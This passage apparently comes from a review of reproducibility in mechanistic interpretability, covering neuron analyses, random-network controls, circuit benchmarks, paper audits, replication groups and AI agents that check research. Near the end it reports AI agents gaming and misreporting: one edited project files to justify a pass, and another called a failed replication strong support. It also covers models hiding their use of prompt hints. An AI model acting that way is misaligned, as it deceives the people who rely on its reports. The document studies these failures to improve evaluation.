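- A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
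- A language model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure comes from the easiest comparison, which is with random text. The label "references to coffee" would probably pass that test even for the feature that fires on coffins, because random text seldom mentions either. Passages chosen to resemble the real triggers would make the test harder. The 73 per cent figure is stronger evidence, because that test uses the description to predict how much the neuron fires and measures the effect on the model.

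### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

Ronge and colleagues had recommended studying a feature's effects on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, did something similar for neurons. A neuron adds

a(x) · w

to the residual stream. Its activation a(x) depends on the text, but its output vector w is fixed after training. The neuron can therefore fire for many different reasons, but it can only ever add more or less of w, or of −w when its activation is negative.

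One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". An automatic description of the text that activates the neuron does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated things. The John neuron, for example, is polysemantic by the definition researchers adopted in 2020, but its output is simple. Part of the disagreement over whether neurons are "clean" is therefore about whether to judge them by what they respond to or by what they output. The 1 per cent figure cannot be used to check Cammarata's 90 per cent because it comes from another model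 and measures something different.

The same study addressed two other objections to analyzing single neurons. Some researchers had argued that a concept's representation changes between layers, so neurons in different layers cannot be compared. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Others had objected that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

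*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons, which require no training, with trained tools. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features also have trouble matching probes. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

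### How many neurons, and on which text

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons rose in every family of conventional models:

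| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Both trends are compatible with each neuron having one clear function. But fully explaining a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would require accounting for 286,000 neurons, so the model as a whole would not be easy to understand even if each neuron were. This lends some support to Hilton's complaint. Using a sparse autoencoder would not necessarily help, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features.

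Goodfire's 7.8 per cent also leaves out a group of neurons that the model uses for every token, which the test did not change. inneratom-ai calculates that, with those neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or needs 12 per cent if all of them are ranked together. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. The router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so the expert's neurons seem to fire on a narrow range of things. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this also applies to the model that Goodfire studied.

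The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work but noted that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Weak activations that hardly affect average loss could also matter on rare prompts.

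Evidence about neurons doesn't settle whether superposition exists elsewhere in a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 small, for example, the 36,864 neurons in the 12 MLP layers all write to a stream of 768 numbers. The autoencoders that Heap, Korznikov, Ronge and their colleagues tested were all trained on the residual stream, so an absence of superposition in neurons would not make such tools unnecessary.

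It is therefore undecided whether superposition occurs in the residual stream and what share of neurons have a single function. For InceptionV1, Cammarata's re-reading has seriously weakened the original argument, but it rests on his own judgement, and he helped make that argument. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test his figure of 90 per cent for language models.

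## Rules for checking that have come out of these cases

Nobody can settle whether 90 per cent of neurons have one main job without first agreeing on what counts as one job. Other claims in this literature have run into similar trouble, and researchers have drawn six main rules from the experience:

| Rule | Case that shows the need for it |
|---|---|
| State the exact claim and the exact ablation | Seven well-known papers made seven different sets of choices, so their faithfulness scores are not comparable |
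| Test on prompts that played no part in finding the circuit | When "Mary" occurs three times, the name circuit scores more than twice as high as the model it is meant to explain |
| Compare with random circuits and untrained networks | A search for the position signal succeeded in an MLP layer with random weights |
| Test against a rival explanation | Interventions that seemed to confirm the coset account had similar effects in networks that have no exact cosets to use |
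| Try the method first where the answer is known | Researchers judged ACDC by a greater-than circuit that could lose about half its edges with little effect |
| Fix the analysis in advance | Redwood raised its score for induction heads from 35 to 86 per cent by adjusting the explanation against the same test |

Part of the field already follows some of these rules. Gao and Gao compared their circuit with random sets of heads and found that one of their tests was worthless. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists cherry-picked examples, missing baselines and poor reproducibility among the field's problems.

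### Exact claims and new prompts

Researchers can mean different things by "faithfulness". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that some researchers look for the components that help a model do a task, while others look for every component that affects its performance, including those that make it worse. Some studies search for one kind of circuit and then score it as if it were the other.

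The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce a patching result, then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose a patch raises that probability from 0.40 to 0.50 and the probability of "not urgent" from 0.20 to 0.25. By the study's metric, the component promotes "urgent". But "urgent" is still twice as probable as "not urgent", so the logit difference is unchanged and the component has no effect on the decision.

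Sometimes the original team tries new prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did with prices and number sequences, but more often a later team does. Mueller and colleagues built the rule into their benchmark, whose private test set for indirect objects uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. New names alone are a mild test, though, because problems with the name circuit appeared when the sentence structure changed.

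### The dead salmon

The case for random controls has a precedent in brain imaging. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions separately and did not correct for the number of tests. At a threshold of 5 per cent, 10,000 tests on pure noise would give about 500 false positives. Neuroscientists later found deeper problems, including research groups that reached different results from the same data.

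Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same weakness and some worse ones. They use "dead salmon" to mean an explanation produced by a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. To make a simple one, they gave random weights to BERT, an older language model from Google, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They found patterns of activity that correlated with whether the sentence was positive. The standard correction for multiple tests would remove these patterns, but not an effect that is much larger than chance and just as large in a random network as in a trained one.

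For that they propose running the same analysis on B randomized copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If four copies out of 100 match or beat the real network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Even 20 copies can give a p of 0.048 if none of them matches or beats the real network.

They tried this on three kinds of probe, using 100 randomized copies each time. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on the randomized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activity on their names. The token vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Layers with random weights reduced this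 to about 38 per cent by the end of the model, while trained layers raised it slightly.

Most of BERT's layers may still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the trained layers with random ones measures only what the trained layers add, while comparing them with guessing also counts the information that was already there. Something similar probably made Heap and colleagues' random transformers look interpretable.

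### Explanations as statistical estimates

Random controls do not help when several explanations all beat chance. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, much like the effect of a drug in a trial. The researcher first states which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation *e* is the one with the lowest average error

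L(e) = E_q [ D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

where q is a question from the stated set and D measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be what the model outputs if a given head takes a given value. The researcher then reports how large the remaining error is, how much the result varies between samples, and whether only one explanation achieves it.

The choice of tests can decide which circuit is accepted as the explanation. In the paper's example, a model copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. When the components outside the circuit are set to zero, A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring small circuits still leaves a tie between A and B. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Once the tests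 include interventions like this, only the circuit with both components makes no errors. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates, and the paper leaves that problem open. Until someone finds them, it recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits.

Some object that the field needs better methods more than statistics. The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers reinvented case by case. It does not dispute the belief that a network runs one true algorithm, but argues that the evidence must then single that algorithm out. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas, not test them.

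The scheme makes a researcher's choice of questions visible, but it cannot stop the researcher from choosing ones that favour a preferred explanation. The paper's experiments concern probes, so the evidence that random controls expose weak circuits comes from other work, such as Shi and colleagues' comparisons.

### Transformers with known circuits

A researcher who knows the right answer can check a method directly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents the compiler that several of the re-tests above relied on, which turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. In the program that computes the share of x's so far, an MLP layer marks each letter 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks. For "xacx" the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the last answer is 0.5. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual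 stream, so researchers know exactly where to look.

In a compiled network, most weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. Trained networks are much less tidy, so a method could succeed on a compiled network and fail on a real model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a circuit to a component of the network, swapped activity between inputs in both the circuit and the network, and penalized any disagreement between the two. An earlier form of this training still let components outside the circuit influence the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activity of those components and penalized any change in the output.

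The collection has 86 models, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the name circuit. Their weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do. On 16 of the models, ACDC clearly beat an older method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). That comparison was much less clear in Conmy and colleagues' study. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but the version that averages several slopes was competitive with ACDC.

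Each of these models does one small task, so none has to pack many concepts into a limited space. Training also controls the components outside the circuit only on the task's inputs, so they may behave differently on other inputs. Failure on these models counts against a method, but a method that works on them may still fail on a language model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares methods on real language models, using tasks that cover indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones with up to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark also includes a network trained to implement a known circuit for the indirect-object task. Anyone can submit a method to its public leaderboards.

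In the first of two tracks, a method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them. One of the two scores is the average distance between the corrected faithfulness ratio and 1, so 0 is best. For the network with the known circuit, the benchmark measures instead how well a method ranks the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. These are some of the results for indirect objects:

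| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen2.5 | Ranking of true edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| The same, with average values as replacements | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| The same, with slopes averaged between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

The last method had the best results overall, but a high rank does not prove that a method finds the right circuit. Patching every edge came first on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores in the table's last column, where the true edges were known. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave this slow method too few examples, and the last column comes from a single small network.

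A method's rank also depends on the test. The benchmark ablates with values from another prompt, which favours methods that searched in the same way and may explain why searching with average values did so badly on GPT-2 small. The benchmark also ranks methods only on how they find components, and does not test what algorithm those components follow.

In the second track, a method must locate a variable inside the model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Replacing that variable with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than single dimensions of the model's activations. For the answer token in the colour questions, the averages across layers in Gemma-2-2B were 95 per cent for alignment search, 89 for single dimensions and 76 for autoencoder features. For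 the carried 1, no method averaged more than 33 per cent in that model.

A high rank on the benchmark should also be interpreted with care, because the framework allows the flexible non-linear mappings that Sutter and colleagues warned about. A submission could in principle rank first by performing the computation in its mapping instead of finding it in the network.

### Rival explanations and analyses fixed in advance

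Benchmarks do not replace a test between two stated explanations. The clearest such tests come from small networks, where researchers can write both explanations as formulas. Zhong and colleagues found measurements on which the clock and pizza algorithms must differ, and Wu and colleagues turned explanations of how networks do group multiplication into guarantees of the networks' accuracy. Nobody has yet stated a rival to the name circuit's algorithm precisely enough for such a test.

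Fixing the analysis in advance is a newer practice. Mahale did it for the name circuit, and a few other papers from 2026 have done the same. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each of its analyses according to when its rules were set. For one set of arithmetic problems, its preset rules required a gain of 8.25 percentage points. The measured gain was 6.4, and the paper recorded the result as unclear. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports a result opposite to its prediction about the geometry of autoencoder features. Without a fixed plan, readers might have suspected that the analysis had been steered toward that result.

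*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that numerical pass marks help because a claim that misses one has failed, and its author cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim. The paper traces three of its most useful results to such failures. One was that, near the end of training, attribution patching ran opposite to the measured effects of patching.

However, planning an analysis does not fix a bad measurement. One of the planned analyses in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* produced no usable score because its sanity check did no better than always giving the most common answer.

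### An audit of ten papers

A causal claim rests on assumptions that the experiment itself may not test. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the patch does not switch on an unused pathway, which is what Makelov and colleagues found it could do. In May 2026 Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers state such assumptions. They picked ten papers by hand to cover circuits and patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including several discussed above. One person coded each paper on four questions:

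| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 8 only implied a causal claim, 2 made one without a basis |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a section of their own, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether they might be false? | 0 fully, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Does it treat a good score as support for the causal claim without stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

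The two papers that kept scores and causes apart were both critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

Lin and Liu do not offer these counts as estimates for the whole field. They added a second audit, in which two coders assessed 30 papers, and report that none had a section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell what sections a paper contained. They also agreed only weakly on how much each paper disclosed (Cohen's kappa of 0.26).

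The audit is unfair to Wang and colleagues in places. It lists their circuit as having 10 heads instead of 26, and it criticizes them for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. They had designed their completeness test to catch one kind of parallel circuit. The audit does show that readers of these ten papers had to work out the assumptions for themselves.

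Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. They also want authors to list their assumptions, test each one or say what would refute it, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. Lin and Liu hope conferences will add this to their checklists, but admit that authors might respond with boilerplate.

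*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four families of methods on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. None met all three. The paper rated the results of probes as reproducible, but not those of sparse autoencoders.

### Continuous public review

Useful checks often appear outside papers. Variengien's causal scrubbing test of the name circuit, for example, was a comment under a forum post. Lan and colleagues propose supplementing ordinary peer review with a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, and comment on any part of a published study at any time. Because checking other people's work now does little for a researcher's career, the platform would give contributors a visible record of what they had done. It would also trace each claim back to the results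 it depends on, and warn the claim's followers if one of those results failed. Over time, the community would turn recurring points into guidelines that anyone could challenge.

Lan and colleagues answer several objections to guidelines, including the view that nobody needs them if steering a model works. They reply that someone still has to define "works" and check that the test resembles real use. Ronge and colleagues' erratic steering results support this reply.

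Lan and colleagues respond to the worry that standards would restrict research by arguing that guidelines should set only minimum requirements, each with a reason, and that the community should drop any that prove arbitrary. Others say the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues agree that nobody should trust a finished framework yet, but they want drafting to start now because a larger and more varied body of work would be harder to organize later. They also expect general techniques such as activation patching to outlast current tools.

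These answers are reasonable, but they concern a platform that had no active users when the paper appeared. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call the proposal and a similar one "largely conceptual", though three of the proposal's authors, including Lan, also co-wrote the survey. The survey's own protocol is more specific. Researchers should ablate a circuit and compare the damage with that from ablating random components of the same size, run the circuit alone against the same kind of control, and check whether the intervention disturbs unrelated behaviour. They should then repeat the analysis with other random seeds and rephrased prompts. This protocol is also only a recommendation so far, and Barez and colleagues warn that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies.

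## Who repeats the work: researchers, organisations and AI agents

Resources are a practical worry because hardly anyone checks circuit claims for a living. Most re-tests came from people who had another reason to do them. Variengien re-examined a circuit he had helped publish. Stander and colleagues had a rival explanation to defend, Shone and Dunlap were on a fellowship, and Joseph Miller, who led the study of faithfulness scores, was writing a software library.

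These groups overlap. Neel Nanda co-wrote the clock account of modular addition, the matrix account of group multiplication and the criticism of subspace patching. Bilal Chughtai co-wrote the matrix account and Miller's study. So a re-test in this field is often a new experiment by people who know the first team or belong to it. These people can more easily spot details missing from a paper, but they also tend to use the same few models and prompts.

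### Rerunning code and rewriting it

Few people rewrite an experiment from scratch, although Miller found that doing so makes bugs and poor design choices much easier to notice than rerunning released code does. Someone can run a script without knowing whether it ablates nodes or edges, but anyone rewriting it has to choose, and may then notice that the paper describes one method but reports scores for the other.

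Miller suspects that many AI safety papers contain important errors that nobody notices. Rewriting an experiment takes a long time and earns little credit. Miller did it mainly because the library needed the code anyway. Researchers with that motive will mostly recheck whichever experiments their tools happen to cover.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) put 13 methods of finding circuits into one software library. They had validated seven of them only on GPT-2 and the indirect-object task. A common library makes scores easier to compare, but one bug can affect everyone who uses it.

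Many checks never become papers. One researcher repeated an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to misbehave in other ways. The effect remained after the researcher removed one class of examples from the training data, but the researcher mentioned this only in a Twitter comment, which readers of the original paper are unlikely to find. Details that authors explain by email or on a call can be lost in the same way.

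### Second Look Research

In *zroe1's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Zephaniah Roe, a student, complained that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. Roe wrote that one was mostly false and had good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup. Roe did not name the paper, because a fair accusation would have required about ten hours of careful work first. One reader objected that the complaint was just noise without examples.

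Roe estimated that a junior researcher could judge a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year. Another reader had spent far longer on a single paper. Nanda was willing to help fund a good effort but worried that replicators would confuse misleading results with fragile ones, which are sound but depend on undocumented details. Roe replied that a fragile result can quickly become misleading, depending on what the paper claims.

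The outcome was Second Look Research, which ran its first fellowship in the summer of 2026. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes its plan to build each experiment from scratch as the paper describes it, compare the results, and then look for anything odd, such as a missing baseline or a limitation visible only in the code. If a replication fails, the team contacts the authors, and it will attach their comments if they cannot agree. It pays fellows instead of offering bounties because computing alone can cost thousands of dollars.

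According to the plan, a team told to find bad papers will find them, and most papers are expected to hold up with two minor issues at most. The five criteria for choosing a paper are its influence, how much other research depends on it, the cost, how recent it is, and whether it seems unlikely to replicate. But the last criterion favours papers that are more likely to fail, so the group's failure rate will not be a fair estimate for the whole field.

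Some readers doubted that such a group was needed, arguing that important findings attract scrutiny anyway and that AI companies may check them internally. The founder answered that outsiders never see internal checks, and that other research already depends on a finding by the time everyone relies on it.

In one of its replications, Arav Dhoot repeated a study by Emmons and colleagues on whether a model's written reasoning reveals that it took its answer from a hint in the prompt. The original study tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and found the same pattern. The models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. They rarely followed hints that required a calculation, and when they did, they wrote the calculation out.

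Dhoot used only questions that a model could already answer. This filter halved the rate at which one Gemini model followed the harder hints. Without the filter, the rate was close to the original figure, so the difference came from the filter, not a failure to replicate.

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated an experiment that Lindsey had run on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers ask a model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, then measure how strongly that word appears in the model's activity. The two instructions had different effects in all 14 open models, including one with only 270 million parameters. The team therefore doubts that the effect involves a model monitoring its own thoughts, and suspects that the instruction simply marks some tokens for attention heads to read. Nobody has yet traced the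 circuit that this explanation proposes, and neither replication re-tested a published circuit claim.

In August 2026 the group proposed rerunning selected safety experiments whenever a major new model comes out. A trusted undergraduate would run them overnight and check the results, usually for less than $5,000 a paper, and the group would publish even if nothing had changed. It planned to start with papers it had already replicated, because other teams' code was often incomplete or not public, or used different settings from the paper. Writing up the results could take longer than the engineering.

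A reader raised the concern that once a paper is in a model's training data, the model may recognise the experiment and behave differently. The group suggested private versions of the most important tests. A similar problem arises with AI agents that do interpretability research, because they may have read the paper they are supposed to replicate.

### An agent that runs the code

*The Story is Not the Science* introduced MechEvalAgent in February 2026, a set of AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code that check interpretability research. Some compare the plan, the code and the conclusions. Others rerun the code and repeat the experiment without access to the report, so they cannot copy the expected numbers. The rest test whether the finding extends to a new model or new data.

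The team tried it on 30 projects. AI agents had replicated published research in ten of them and explored open questions in another ten. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. Over 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check.

These rates overstate how much of the research was wrong. A project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. A sound project with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in each run would fail the check 27 per cent of the time. Many failures were missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which the research agents often later fixed.

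Other failures affected the conclusions. A project on unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit, although ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. A project on acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not said so.

The most striking failure came when an agent tried to replicate Wang and colleagues' work on the indirect-object circuit. It got a score of −4.2 per cent, compared with their 87 per cent, which means its circuit made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. Yet the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, so anyone who read only the conclusion would have counted the failed replication as a success. The researchers suspect that the agent was repeating what it had learned in training.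 The score is little evidence against the published circuit, since the agent may have built or tested its own version badly.

Human reviewers using the same checklists as MechEvalAgent found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the reviewers missed. It usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a human's, while the reviewers averaged 2.2 hours. Its agreement with the reviewers was above 80 per cent, but fell to about 45 per cent when it could not run code.

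The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer, so this is not an independent test. Some disagreements were also matters of taste, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as a fault. MechEvalAgent also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it occasionally altered code it was instructed to copy exactly.

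### Agents that already know the answer

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied agents that explain what each part of a known circuit does. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of components and 20 prompts. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses about one component and chose experiments to test them, often with prompts of its own. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched.

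On six published circuit analyses, including those of the greater-than and indirect object tasks, the AI agent came fairly close to the human experts. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step did about as well.

The team then asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data. Claude listed the heads by layer and number and described their functions. It listed five duplicate-token heads where Wang and colleagues had three, but it was clearly recalling their paper. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. In its ordinary work, the agent showed little sign of this knowledge. It never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still made mistakes.

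To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled copies:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

If the agent relied only on memory, noise would make no difference, but accuracy fell sharply only when α exceeded 0.7. At lower values, the agent may have filled the gaps from memory or recovered the pattern from the noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention and α is 0.6. "Mary" keeps at least 0.24, while the shuffled copy may give another word 0.36. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak falls on different words while the real one stays on "Mary". Running the same test on a circuit Claude could not have read about would help separate the two explanations.

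Scoring an agent by its final answer also ignores how it reached that answer. The agent wrote new prompts to test whether its hypotheses generalized, which the one-step system could not do, but this did not raise its score.

The experts' descriptions are not always complete either. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label could still be right for the sentences that Tigges and colleagues studied. Even so, an agent could lose marks for accurately describing the head's broader behaviour.

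### Swapping heads instead of matching experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They first swap the weights that decide where each head attends (KQ), then the weights that decide what it writes (OV). After each swap, they measure the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

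distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

Heads in the same group should be close together and far from other groups. The silhouette score measures this. If *a* is a head's average distance from its own group and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group. These are the average scores:

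| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | One-step system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups score higher than random ones on every task, which is new evidence for the published groupings, although the score for coloured objects is barely above zero. The test covers only attention heads, so it could not assess the MLP layers that do most of the computation in the greater-than task. It also checks only the grouping, so an agent that swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads would get the same score. Two heads that barely affect the output could look interchangeable whatever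 they do. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

### Published circuits as the answer key

Other systems still treat published circuits as the right answer. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that prunes GPT-2 small down to a circuit. Khadka trained it on variants of the indirect-object, greater-than and Python documentation tasks, then tested it on seven new behaviours. Earlier researchers had named 44 important heads across six of these behaviours, and the program's circuits contained 42 of them.

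Khadka calls this "ground-truth recovery" and argues that the circuits capture the real mechanism, since people had found the heads independently of the program's reward. But the measure doesn't penalise extra heads, so the entire model would score 44 out of 44. The program's circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, enough to include many of the model's 144 heads. Khadka checked that random circuits of the same size failed to reproduce the behaviour. It would also help to know how many of the 44 heads those random circuits contain.

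When published circuits are used this way, their mistakes can become part of the standard for judging later work. For example, if researchers use the full greater-than circuit as the answer key, a search that correctly leaves out its unnecessary edges scores worse than one that includes them. A language model that has memorised the original paper can also reproduce its errors and get full marks from a judge that has also read it. Gupta and colleagues' method of training networks to follow a chosen circuit could avoid these problems if the circuits are new and the answers stay private.
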